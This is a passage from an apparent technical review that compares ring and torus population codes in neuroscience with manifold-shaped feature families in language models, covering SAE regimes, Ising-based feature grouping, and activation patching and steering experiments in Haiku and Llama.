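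The weight rule can still apply, because it describes connections at a single moment. To test it on a feature family, a researcher would order two sets of features by preferred value and measure how much of the variation in the weights between them depends only on the difference in preferred value. For two features with directions d_i and e_k, the attention weight is (W_Q d_i) · (W_K e_k). A good fit would reduce the table of pairwise weights to one curve.

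With small families, a good fit can easily arise by chance. Ten features for character count and ten for line width would have 100 pairwise weights. If both sets had the same even spacing, there would be 19 possible differences, and averaging the weights at each difference would explain about 18% of the variance (18/99) even if the weights were random. Predicting the weights of a feature left out of the fit avoids this problem. The researcher also has to run the same test on the untransformed directions, because features on similar curves already have similarities that depend on distance. Only the change that the head makes to this pattern is evidence about what the head computes.

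Haiku's features and probes cover wider ranges at higher character counts, so the band of high scores probably broadens for long lines. A logarithmic axis might make the features equally wide, but a fixed difference in characters would then change in size along the axis. For example, 40 and 50 differ by 25%, while 140 and 150 differ by 7%. Whether "aluminum." fits depends on the difference in characters, which is ten for both pairs. The best axis for describing the tuning curves may therefore be the wrong one for the weights, and a compact account of the family may need both a linear and a logarithmic axis.

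## Finding the encoded variable from joint activity without labels

Tuned cells stay unexplained if nobody thinks of the right variable to measure. The ring model predicts the shape of a population's joint activity, so researchers can start from that shape instead. If the activity of many cells traces a closed loop, the cells probably encode a circular variable, and the position on the loop is an estimate of its value.

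### From a cloud of points to a coordinate

Researchers first divide the recording into short time windows, often a tenth or a fifth of a second long. Each window gives one point in the population's activity space, so half an hour of recording gives a cloud of thousands of points. A loop in this cloud may bend through so many dimensions that principal component analysis doesn't reveal it.

Neuroscientists often flatten such a cloud with an algorithm called Isomap. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two points along the links. It then places the points in a few dimensions so that straight-line distances match those distances as closely as possible.

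The bank of twelve compass cells shows why this helps. Among the cells' twelve preferred directions, headings 30° apart produce responses that are 42 spikes per second apart in the twelve-dimensional space. Headings 90° apart activate entirely different cells, and so do headings 180° apart, so the responses are 63 apart in both cases. Straight-line distance therefore can't distinguish a quarter turn from a half turn, but distance along the links can, since it is 126 for a quarter turn and 253 for a half turn.

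Persistent homology tests whether a cloud of points has holes. It surrounds every point with a ball, grows all the balls together, and links two points when their balls touch. In the compass example, neighbouring balls touch at a radius of 21, and the twelve points form a closed chain around a hole. At a radius of 31, every ball touches every other and the hole closes. A bar from 21 to 31 records the hole's lifetime, and researchers call the full set of bars a barcode. Scattered points also form holes by chance, but these usually close soon after they appear. Researchers judge whether a bar is long enough to matter by comparing it with bars from recordings in which they have shifted each cell's spikes by a random amount of time.

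The test works only for shapes with holes. An open curve, a flat sheet and a solid ball all give the same barcode, so persistent homology could detect a ring of weekdays in a language model but not a line of character counts.

Once they know the shape, researchers fit a curve through the cloud, measure distance along it, and assign each moment the value at the nearest point on the curve. The activity alone doesn't show where zero lies or which way round is positive. Distance along the curve may also differ from the variable itself. Researchers usually take the square root of the rates first, which makes Poisson noise about equally large everywhere. A small change δ in the variable s then moves the point by a squared distance of

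Σ (f_i′(s) δ / 2√f_i(s))² = J(s) δ² / 4

where J is the Fisher information. If the bank is equally precise everywhere, equal distances along the curve are equal steps in the variable. In the optimal bank of efficient-coding theory, √J is proportional to the prior, so the recovered coordinate would be the value's percentile instead of the value. A number scale recovered in this way could come out compressed, with nothing in the activity to reveal it.

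### The head-direction ring in waking and sleep

In a 2019 analysis, researchers applied this method to recordings from seven mice with electrodes in the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, which sends the heading signal to the postsubiculum. They used every cell recorded there, without selecting for tuning. As the mice foraged, the joint activity formed a ring. The detailed results come from the three best cases, in which the recovered direction was typically within about 29° of the measured one. The sessions from these mice included 9 to 50 cells.

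Tuning curves calculated from position on the ring captured 71% of the variance of ordinary tuning curves. In one mouse, measured head direction left about 25% of the cells' shared variation unexplained, while ring position left about 6%. The researchers suggest that the ring follows the mouse's own estimate of its heading, which can be wrong or change before the head turns. Ring position also has a built-in advantage because it is calculated from the same spikes it is supposed to explain.

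During REM sleep, the activity stayed on the same ring, but the angle wandered at random, with no favoured values. Activity that strayed from the ring tended to return. The angle wandered 20 to 50 times faster than it would in a matching model with only independent noise in each cell. Noise in an input that pushes activity around the ring, such as the turning signal, could explain the difference. In non-REM sleep the ring became a cone, with direction running around it and the overall firing rate falling towards the tip. The population therefore encoded one variable in waking and REM sleep but at least two in non-REM sleep.

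A ring in waking activity is weak evidence of how the cells are connected. The joint activity would trace a loop as the head turned full circle even if every cell received its own heading signal from the eyes. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* distinguishes structure that periodic inputs impose from structure that a network generates. Recordings made during sleep separate the two, because the head is still and the senses supply almost no information about direction. If the same combinations of cells keep firing together, the brain itself must be coordinating them. However, this test doesn't show where the coordination originates. The thalamic cells could be copying a ring in another brain area, and the researchers couldn't rule this out.

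Duszkiewicz and colleagues repeated the analysis in the mouse postsubiculum. They built the ring only from cells already classified as head-direction cells, so the measured heading influenced the result. The fast-spiking cells are a cleaner test because they were not used to build the ring. During waking, position on the ring reproduced the irregular tuning curves of all 427 fast-spiking cells. It also gave similar curves in REM sleep, for which 317 of these cells and 1,148 head-direction cells were available. The irregular tuning therefore follows the internal heading signal even without heading information from the outside world.

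### Cells that lose their tuning but keep the ring

Landmarks can also disappear while an animal is awake and moving. Asumbisa, Peyrache and Trenholm (2022), in *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, recorded from the same thalamic nucleus in mice that had gone blind by about one month of age. The 151 head-direction cells in 13 of these mice had stable tuning. When the researchers rotated the uncleaned floor of the arena, the preferred directions rotated with it, which suggested that the mice were navigating by smell. After they destroyed the smell-sensing neurons in the nose, the tuning disappeared. Sighted mice without a sense of smell also lost their tuning when the lights went out.

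Asumbisa and colleagues could not identify the cells by their tuning, so they used a classifier based on spike timing, which had been 90% accurate in blind mice with normal smell. In nine mice without sight or smell, the joint activity still formed a ring. When the researchers calculated a separate tuning curve for each full turn of the head, which took about 25 seconds on average, the curves were sharp. The preferred directions of all the cells recorded together drifted by the same amount, so averaging over ten minutes had flattened the ordinary tuning curves, and an experimenter using only those would have concluded that the cells encoded nothing.

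These mice still had a sense of balance, which signals how fast the head is turning. That signal can move activity around a ring, but a given turning speed produces the same signal whether the mouse starts out facing north or south, so it can't determine which cells should fire together. The activity also moved around the ring less than the head turned, especially on fast turns.

### The torus of grid cells

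Each grid cell, found in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, fires at many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* that a rodent's grid cells form a handful of groups called modules, and that all the cells in a module share one lattice, shifted by different amounts. A module therefore has a short description: one lattice, plus two numbers for each cell's shift.

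When a rat moves one lattice spacing in either of two directions, the activity of the whole module returns to its starting point. The activity should therefore lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which wraps around in two directions. A torus has a barcode with four long bars. One represents the single connected piece, two represent the loops around and along the tube, and one represents the hollow inside.

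Covering a surface takes more cells than covering a ring. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules by their spatial firing patterns. They excluded cells that were also tuned to head direction, which left 65 to 149 cells per module. In an open box, all six modules had the four long bars that indicate a torus, each longer than any bar in 1,000 shuffled versions. The torus also appeared on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the lattices of individual cells. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing in the box better than the rat's actual position did.

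The torus also appeared in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module had no torus in either state, and a mixture of cell types explains this better than a shortage of cells, which Gardner and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. That module had 72 cells, but another with only 65 showed the torus in both states. In the other module that lacked a torus in slow-wave sleep, the torus reappeared when the researchers analysed only the 69 cells that fire in bursts. Both modules without a torus in slow-wave sleep had many cells of another type, most of which also respond to head direction.

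The torus could not simply have come from the space the cells encode, because the floor of a box isn't a torus. Models without recurrent connections can produce a torus too, but Gardner and colleagues argue that only recurrent models predict that it stays the same across environments and in sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* adds evidence from mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. The mice could move in only one dimension, yet their grid cell activity still covered a two-dimensional torus. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear, so recurrent connections may not be the whole explanation.

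### Three ways for features to share a manifold

In all these recordings, the experimenters had already narrowed down the population, by where they placed the electrodes or by selecting tuned cells. A language model's residual stream carries many variables at once, and nothing like anatomy separates them. Bhalla and colleagues describe an activation vector as a sum of points from whichever manifolds are relevant to the current token:

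x = Σ_{i∈S} f_i(m_i)

Here S is the set of active manifolds, m_i is the position on manifold i, and f_i places that manifold in the activation space. If two circles are active and the positions on them vary independently, the cloud is a torus, even though no single variable has that shape. Researchers therefore need to sort the features into groups before studying the shape of any one manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a group of features can represent a manifold with embedding dimension k.

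| Regime | Features in the group | Activity along the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most k | The same features are active everywhere |
| Shattering | Many more than k | One or a few features are active in each region, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Several redundant features are active in each region, and neighbouring sets overlap heavily |

The first test of SAEs used artificial data with known manifolds. There were six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and helices. The resulting 48 manifolds lay in random directions in a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training points was the sum of positions on four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. Each SAE had 512 features and allowed a fixed number of them, between 3 and 25, to be active at once. As this number increased across SAEs, the result changed from shattering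 to capture and then to dilution.

Bhalla and colleagues report that capture was best with about four active features. This is surprisingly few, because four manifolds of these shapes take up about ten dimensions on average, and four active features allow only one per manifold. The features grouped most cleanly when about 8 to 16 were active, which is closer to those ten dimensions.

An SAE also can't strictly capture the circles in the benchmark. The circles are centred on the origin, so their coordinates are negative half the time, but an SAE's activations can't be negative. Two features can therefore reach only the wedge between their directions. Covering the whole circle takes at least three features, one more than the definition of capture allows.

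The SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B departed much further. Bhalla and colleagues took activations from layer 19 for nine variables, including age, temperature, colour, weekday and year. For each variable, they added SAE features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features passed the manifold's embedding dimension, then levelled off. Individual features reconstructed short, nearly straight pieces of the manifold, and together they covered it. Bhalla and colleagues classify this as dilution in all five types of SAE they trained.

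The tuning curves show the same fragmentation. Across 199 years, the ten strongest features in each SAE had smooth, overlapping curves, including periodic ones for the last digit. For weekdays, the researchers used 420 sentences that varied the day and the time. They also sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the weekday circle and marked which feature was most active at each. Different features dominated near different days, but the borders depended on the type of SAE. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features divided the space into angular sectors, while those trained with a simple penalty on activity divided it with flat boundaries.

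### Grouping features by direct coupling

To find groups without knowing the variables, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics, which neuroscientists had already used to describe cells that fire together. They set s_i to 1 if feature i is active on a token and −1 if it isn't, and modelled the probability of each pattern as

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i )

The term h_i accounts for how often feature i is active. The coupling J_ij measures how far features i and j depend on each other given the states of all the other features. Suppose A and B are coupled with strength 1, B and C are coupled with strength 1, and all the h terms are zero. If A and C have zero coupling, their correlation is still 0.58 because both are coupled to B. The Ising model therefore avoids the direct link between A and C that a method based on correlation would draw.

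The researchers then look for clusters of features with strong couplings of either sign. Negative couplings matter because features that divide a manifold between them are rarely active together. For the same reason, the average sign of the couplings in a group, ρ, helps identify the group's regime. ρ is close to 1 in a capture group, close to −1 in a shattered group, and in between in a diluted group.

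By this measure, an ideal population code can count as dilution. In the compass bank, 24 of the 66 pairs of cells have overlapping sectors and 42 don't. If overlapping pairs have positive couplings and the others have negative ones, the average sign ρ is (24 − 42)/66, or −0.27. In a dense bank with equally wide sectors, about half the pairs overlap and ρ is close to zero. Bhalla and colleagues call dilution the truly problematic regime because it has no coherent organisation, but a perfectly regular bank of head-direction cells would also produce heavy overlap and mixed couplings. A disordered family differs in having irregular tuning, which the average sign doesn't measure.

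They compared the Ising couplings with four other measures of how closely two features are related:

- the cosine similarity of their decoder directions
- the probability that one is active given that the other is
- the correlation between their activation strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often both are active with what chance would predict

The test used the top three features for each of the colour, weekday and temperature manifolds. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

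This test has only nine features, and it is easy for measures of co-activation because colours, weekdays and temperatures mostly appear in different sentences. Features for the same topic will therefore tend to be active together whether or not they form a manifold. Character count, line width and characters remaining would be harder to separate, because all three apply to the same token. The result also doesn't show that the Ising model justifies its computation, since conditional co-activation did about as well. Computation matters here because an SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs.

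Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to an SAE of that size and found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. They also found an unexpected group that seems to track how much uncertainty or measurement error a scientific text describes. They present such findings as hypotheses, and consider the method a workaround until better tools than SAEs are available, because features with mixed selectivity blur the groups. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a less automatic system, Concept Explorer, which arranges SAE features in a hierarchy from broad groups to small neighbourhoods so that a person can browse for families and isolated features. This could help a researcher find candidates, but their shape would still need testing.

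### When decoder directions reveal a family

The failure of decoder similarity seems to conflict with the results from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that model, features for neighbouring character counts have similar directions, so a table of their similarities has a clear band along the diagonal.

The number of features may explain the difference. On the rippled circle in Gurnee and colleagues' toy model, ten evenly spaced features are 36° apart, so each has a similarity of 0.65 with its neighbours, and a clustering method could link them into a chain. Three evenly spaced features are 120° apart and have a similarity of −0.2, so the same method would separate them. Choosing only the top three features could therefore hide a family that would be detectable with all its members included. The effect would be stronger if Bhalla and colleagues chose these three with the step-by-step method from their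 reconstruction test, which favours features whose directions differ from those already chosen.

Negative similarities could still be useful. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so −0.2 would stand out. Clustering by the absolute value of the similarity, as the Ising method does with couplings, might recover the group.

The two studies also had different aims. Gurnee and colleagues had already selected the ten features by their tuning to character count and could put them in order. Their band shows that the directions in a known family are orderly, but not that someone could find the family among millions of unsorted features. To test that, researchers could take a complete family of character-count features in an open model, mix it with features for line width and characters remaining, and see which measures recover it.

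### What could stand in for sleep

A transformer has no activity without input, and it computes all the features at a layer from the same residual stream, so no experiment can remove their shared input the way sleep removes sensory input from head-direction cells. The tests in mice without landmarks are easier to imitate. In Haiku's counting task, line breaks act as landmarks and tokens as steps. Researchers could replace the line breaks with an unrelated token and check whether the count features still activate in the usual order. If their joint activity stays on the usual curve but gives the wrong count, the features are shifting together, like the cells of mice without sight or smell. If they activate in combinations that no real count produces, they depend on the line breaks to stay coordinated.

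For weekday features, a closer analogue of sleep would be text that never mentions or implies a day. The features would be mostly inactive, but any weak activity could still show whether features for neighbouring days remain coupled. Letting the model write freely from an empty prompt would be less informative, because the model would probably mention weekdays in the same patterns as its training text. Those patterns are the main rival explanation for a circle of weekdays in a language model, as Karkada and colleagues showed, and training builds them into the weights before any test begins. Running the same text through a copy of the model with shuffled weights would show how much of the circle comes from the input alone. Separating the effects of word statistics and the model's own computation would require changing the training text.

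## Interventions that move the encoded value

Recording and decoding cannot show whether a network uses a code, because the stimulus, the activity and the behaviour all change together. In an intervention, the experimenter keeps the stimulus the same, sets the population's activity to the pattern that encodes another value, and checks whether the behaviour changes to match that value.

Experimenters can often change only part of the pattern. Suppose the four-unit bank from the decoding section fires its mean counts for 30°. Ten extra spikes from the unit that prefers 90° would turn the population vector from 30° to 49°, and twenty would turn it to 60°. No number of extra spikes from that unit could turn the vector to 90°, because the 0° unit would still fire more than the 180° unit. A partial intervention can show that the network uses a unit's activity, but it is a weaker test of whether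 the network treats the whole bank as one value.

### Stimulating part of a bank

The best-known experiments of this kind concern the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the monkey's visual cortex where neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions of motion. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes the method that Salzman, Britten and Newsome introduced in 1990. A monkey watched a field of moving dots, judged their overall direction, and reported it by looking at a response target, earning a drink if it was right. The researchers used an electrode to measure the preferred direction of a cluster of neurons, then passed a small current through the same electrode while the monkey watched the dots. The current shifted the monkey's choices towards the cluster's preferred direction.

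In displays like these, only some of the dots move together while the rest appear at random, so experimenters can make the task hard enough for a small effect of stimulation to change the judgment. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports a later version of the experiment with 102 stimulation sites in three monkeys. The monkeys judged only direction, but the effect of the current depended on how strongly the neurons at the site were also tuned to disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images that signals depth.

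When neurons have mixed selectivity, stimulating one site can also shift two encoded values. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes stimulation in a neighbouring area, with 20 or 40 microamperes on a random half of the trials. The neurons at one site preferred clockwise rotation of the scene and also rightward motion. Stimulating them biased the monkey's choices towards "clockwise" in one task and "rightward" in the other.

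All these experiments test one cluster at a time, while the stimulus alone drives the rest of the bank. They are good evidence that the monkey's decision depends on the cluster. But when the only choices are two opposite directions, shifting the encoded direction by 20° or by 80° can lead to the same choice, so the choices can't show how the brain combines the clusters.

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, activated individual cells chosen by their tuning. Mice with their heads held in place ran along a 2 m virtual track and had to wait and lick in a reward zone to get sugar water. The researchers imaged about 600 hippocampal cells per session, of which about 140 had place fields on the track. They then activated cells with fields in the reward zone with light for one second whenever the mouse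 crossed a point earlier on the track. About 15 of these cells responded on average, roughly a tenth of the place cells in view. The mice licked more at that point than they had before (p = 0.0098, from 12 sessions with eight mice).

Activating cells with fields near the start of the track did not increase licking, and neither did activating a larger number of cells without place fields, so general excitation doesn't explain the result. The reward-zone cells might still signal "reward" or "lick" rather than a position, but the start-zone cells provide some evidence against this. When Robinson and colleagues activated the start-zone cells halfway along the track, the mice spent more time beyond the reward zone, as expected if they judged themselves to be nearer the start than they were.

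Stimulating place cells also suppressed some of the other place cells, which may help explain how so few cells could affect behaviour. But the stimulation changed the code that the experiment was testing. Over successive trials, the mice began to slow down before they reached the stimulation point. Afterwards, place fields had shifted towards the middle of the track, and mice whose reward-zone cells had been active outside the reward zone licked less in it.

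### A new bump in the fly

In the fly, experimenters can image all the EPG heading cells at once while stimulating some of them. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) did this in tethered flying flies in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*. In darkness, they shone light on a small part of the ring, where the cells carried a light-sensitive protein. A new bump of activity formed there and the old one faded away, as the ring model predicts. When the light went off, the new bump settled at a natural height, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly around the ring.

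Kim and colleagues tested whether the old bump disappeared because the new one blocked the sensory input that sustained it. They lit two places at once, one at constant power and the other at increasing power. Above some level, the second bump always suppressed the first, which points to inhibition within the ring. The bumps also drifted slowly through neighbouring positions. This is evidence against a circuit where the most active cell simply wins, because a bump in such a circuit should sometimes vanish and reappear far away.

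Although the light reached only part of the ring, the experiment tests the whole bank of cells, because the fly's own connections rearranged the other cells' activity to encode a single new heading. The new bump of activity did not significantly change the fly's behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether the fly steers by that heading. The lack of change is only weak evidence that it does not, since the bump seldom followed the fly's turns in tethered flight in the dark, even without stimulation. This may be because the tether removes the normal feedback from turning.

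### Replacing the character count in Haiku

In a language model, a researcher can replace the pattern across the whole population and then observe the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the aluminium prompt, whose last line has 42 characters. They changed the activations to

a_patched = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where a is the original activation, μ₄₂ is the average activation for tokens with a count of 42, and μ_c is the average for another count c. The subtraction removes the average pattern for the old count but keeps whatever else distinguishes this token. If Haiku uses the pattern to decide where lines end, a low value of c should make "aluminum" fit, and a high one should call for a line break.

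Haiku's line-break prediction changed with the substituted count. Gurnee and colleagues made the substitution in three adjacent early layers and for the last two words, "also" and "called", setting the count for "also" six characters lower than the count for "called" to keep the two consistent. Replacing only the part of the pattern in the six-dimensional count subspace was enough to change the prediction, so this subspace carries information that Haiku uses. This result goes further than Bassi and Tomar's subspace tests, which measured only the effect on probes.

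The researchers also removed the subspace by setting the activity along the leading principal directions of the count averages to zero in one early layer. They compared the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size. The model's predictions became much worse only when the next token was a line break. Zero may not correspond to any real count, so some of the damage could come from an unnatural state rather than a missing count, but it's hard to see why an unnatural state alone would leave nearly all the other predictions intact. The substitution is the better test of the code because it should produce a different answer for each count, whereas removal should only make performance worse.

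### Following the curve or cutting across it

The substitution in Haiku jumps from one point on the curve to another, while moving the activity gradually also tests the states in between. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B between the averages for two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. However, neighbouring values are an easy case. If the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between neighbours is 0.90 from the centre, so the line stays near the circle. The midpoint between Tuesday and Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from the point for any day.

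Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes, also in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each answer they averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They moved the activations between every pair of averages in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve, and averaged the resulting outputs over 16 prompts.

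Moving along the curve shifted probability from each day to the next in order, whereas moving along the straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of some lines, unrelated words became more likely than any single answer to the question.

To score a path, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far its outputs strayed from the answers the model gives without intervention. For two probability distributions p and q, they used the distance

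−ln Σ √(p_i q_i)

which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. They took the distance from each output to the nearest point on a curve fitted through the model's natural answers, and summed it along the path. Straight lines scored 2.8 times as high as curved paths on average, which means that their outputs were less natural.

A second study, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026), found almost no difference on the same four tasks. It used the instruction-tuned version of the model and added a third kind of path, which a small network learned from differences between the model's outputs. In the table, the first two columns of scores come from Wurgaft and colleagues and the other three from Oozeer and colleagues. Lower scores mean more natural results.

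| Task | Straight line | Along the curve | Straight line, second study | Along the curve, second study | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The second study is a poor replication, because its straight and curved paths barely moved the model on some tasks. On weekdays, a day was the most likely next word at only 4% to 5% of the steps, and 29% of the paths ended with the target day as the top answer. A path can score well while hardly changing the output. The scores also don't reflect the order of the outputs. On ages, the curved path took the model through 95% of the ages in between, compared with 14% for the learned path, but the curved path scored slightly worse than the straight line.

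Another possible reason the learned path did better on weekdays and months is that it replaced all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, while the other two paths changed only 64 and kept the rest from the original prompt. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a like-for-like comparison. Testing a straight path through all 4,096 dimensions would show how much of the gain comes from the path's shape. The two studies also report very different scores for the same straight-line method, which suggests that they differ in more than the model version, so the factor of 2.8 may not hold in other set-ups.

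For a second line of evidence, Wurgaft and colleagues started from the outputs instead of the activation curve. They chose a natural sequence and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths lay closer to the activation curve than straight lines did. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the path found by the search, compared with 42% for a straight line. The match was much looser for ages, at 47% and 24%.

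These tasks are also close to the best case for finding such a match. The encoded variable is the answer itself, and layer 28 is only about three layers from the output, so its activity may already resemble the distribution of answers. Haiku's character count is a harder test of whether a model computes with a curve, because the count is an intermediate quantity in early layers and the model never states it.

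Steering along a straight line can also change a property unintentionally. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and spread. They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700, aiming to keep the standard deviation at 100. With straight-line steering, the spread had grown large by the time the mean reached 500, while steering along the curve largely preserved it.

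A test that measures only the mean would miss this damage. For comparison, an even mixture of the two end distributions also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is about 224. Sarfati and colleagues plot the effect but do not report its size. Their other method, which follows a curve through the probe directions, kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

### Why pushing one narrow feature leaves the curve

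Steering with a single feature means adding more of its direction to the activation. On the two-unit circle, turning up the second unit took the activity off the circle, from (1, 0) to (1, 1). A transformer might partly correct this because it rescales its activations. Shrinking (1, 1) to length 1 gives the pattern that encodes 45°, so steering would change the encoded value, but by less than intended.

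Rescaling doesn't help if the curve ripples through more dimensions. Suppose the pattern for an angle θ is

x(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)

The pattern for 0° is (1, 0, 1, 0). The pattern for 90° is (0, 1, −1, 0), and a narrow feature for 90° has the same direction. Adding this feature at full strength to the 0° pattern gives (1, 1, 0, 0). The first two coordinates now correspond to 45°, but the true pattern for 45° is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 1). The third coordinates cancel, as they should for 45°, but the fourth stays at 0 instead of rising to 1. No angle's pattern has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the result, and rescaling the result doesn't change this.

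Adding the new pattern at five times the strength causes a different problem. The result, (1, 5, −4, 0), points nearly the same way as the 90° pattern but is 4.6 times as long, so everything else in the residual stream shrinks when the model rescales it. Subtracting the old pattern while adding the new one avoids both problems and gives exactly (0, 1, −1, 0). In a feature family, this means turning down the features that are active now and turning up those for the target value. The substitution in Haiku does the same with averages.

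Recurrent inhibition in the fly's ring network removes the old bump of activity. A transformer's forward pass has no such feedback loop, so the researcher has to set the whole pattern of activations.

Directions that are good for reading a value can also be poor for changing it. A linear decoder gives less weight to noisy directions, even if the value changes the activity strongly along them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares probe directions with Δμ, the difference between the average activations for two classes. It predicts the steering effect of a direction w relative to that of Δμ as

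effect(w) / effect(Δμ) ≈ (a_w / a_Δμ) × cos(w, Δμ)

where a_w and a_Δμ are the strengths at which each direction reaches the same limit on side effects. The probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the limit allowed them only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength. By this formula, their effect is at most about 0.7 of that of Δμ. The prediction reproduced the shape of the measured results well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 over 14 directions in each of six cases. But the behaviours included truthfulness, which isn't a tiled variable, so the figures may not carry over to feature families. The same gap may contribute to the mismatch in Cacioli's study, where steering worked better in an early layer than in the layer with the strongest logarithmic pattern.

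### Right answers through the wrong pathway

An intervention can produce the expected behaviour and still mislead, because an unnatural state may activate units that are silent in ordinary operation. On the two-unit circle, consider a later unit with the response

max(0, x + y − 1.42)

On the circle, x + y never exceeds 1.414, so this unit outputs zero at every heading, but it outputs 0.58 at the off-circle point (1, 1). If the unit pushes the network's answer toward "90°", turning up the second unit will seem to confirm the code, even though the network never uses this pathway at a real heading. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a similar case for patches that add the difference between two class averages. The patch changes the decision only by activating a unit that no natural example activates, and the effect disappears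 once the patched activity returns to the natural range.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions depended on them. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject and choosing "he" or "she", and the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Checking how far the patched activity lay from natural activity failed to identify the interventions that worked through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures ranked these successes as farther from natural activity than genuine ones only 21% to 46% of the time, where chance is 50%. The misleading patches tended to lie closer to natural activity, so an intervention can stay near the curve without working through the model's usual mechanism.

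Liu and Chen's own check limits each later neuron to the range of activations it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision survives. The check identified most of the false successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unnatural.

Interventions optimised by an algorithm are the most exposed to this problem. When Liu and Chen trained a search for the best direction to patch in models with planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways, except in the variant that kept every neuron in its normal range. Among unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the two Pythia models showed signs of depending on neurons outside their normal range. About 30% did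 in one condition with Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen had deliberately barred the search from the directions that the model uses. The patch in Haiku replaces one average with another and involves no such search, so it is probably safer, though nobody has applied this check to it.

A subspace may also encode variables other than the one it is named for. Gurnee and colleagues warn that directions found from one family of features may be shared with many others. They consider this less likely for the character count, because the count is active on almost every token, which leaves little room for sharing. The ablation had little effect on predictions other than line breaks, which supports their view but doesn't rule out a second variable that also matters mainly for line breaks.

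Line width may be a confound. The averages come from text wrapped at 28 widths, and only wide text contains high counts. If all widths contribute equally, tokens with a count of 42 come from lines with an average limit of about 98 characters, and tokens with a count of 140 from lines with an average limit of 145. Replacing the average for 42 with the average for 140 could therefore change the apparent width as well as the count. The effect may be small, since Haiku infers the width mainly from earlier line breaks, which the patch doesn't change. Taking every average from text wrapped at 150 characters would remove the confound. If the count alone is responsible, the patch should then move the line break by the same amount as before.

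## Whether the tuned units belong to the network or to the method of analysis

The substitution that moved Haiku's line breaks replaced one average activation with another, so it didn't depend on the ten character-count features. It shows that Haiku uses the curve, but not that Haiku contains ten units that tile it. A head-direction cell fires whether or not anyone records it, whereas an SAE feature comes from a fitting procedure, and another procedure might have divided the same curve differently. The tuning curves of SAE features could therefore look identical to those of neurons even if the network contains no corresponding units.

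### One geometry, many sets of tuning curves

Kriegeskorte and Wei define the geometry of a representation by the distances between its response patterns for every pair of values. The tuning curves determine these distances, but different sets of curves can produce the same distances. For example, rotating the whole set of patterns leaves every distance unchanged and replaces each unit's curve with a weighted sum of the old ones.

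One possible rotation turns the tuning curves of the twelve compass cells into a set of waves. At the twelve preferred headings, one of the new units responds at a constant 19 spikes per second. Another follows a cosine that swings between 26 and −26 once around the circle, and the rest follow a matching sine and faster waves. None of the new units is narrowly tuned, and most have several peaks. Yet the population's responses to any two of these headings are exactly as far apart as before. A linear decoder does equally well with either bank, provided the noise is equally large in every direction, because it can rotate its weights to match.

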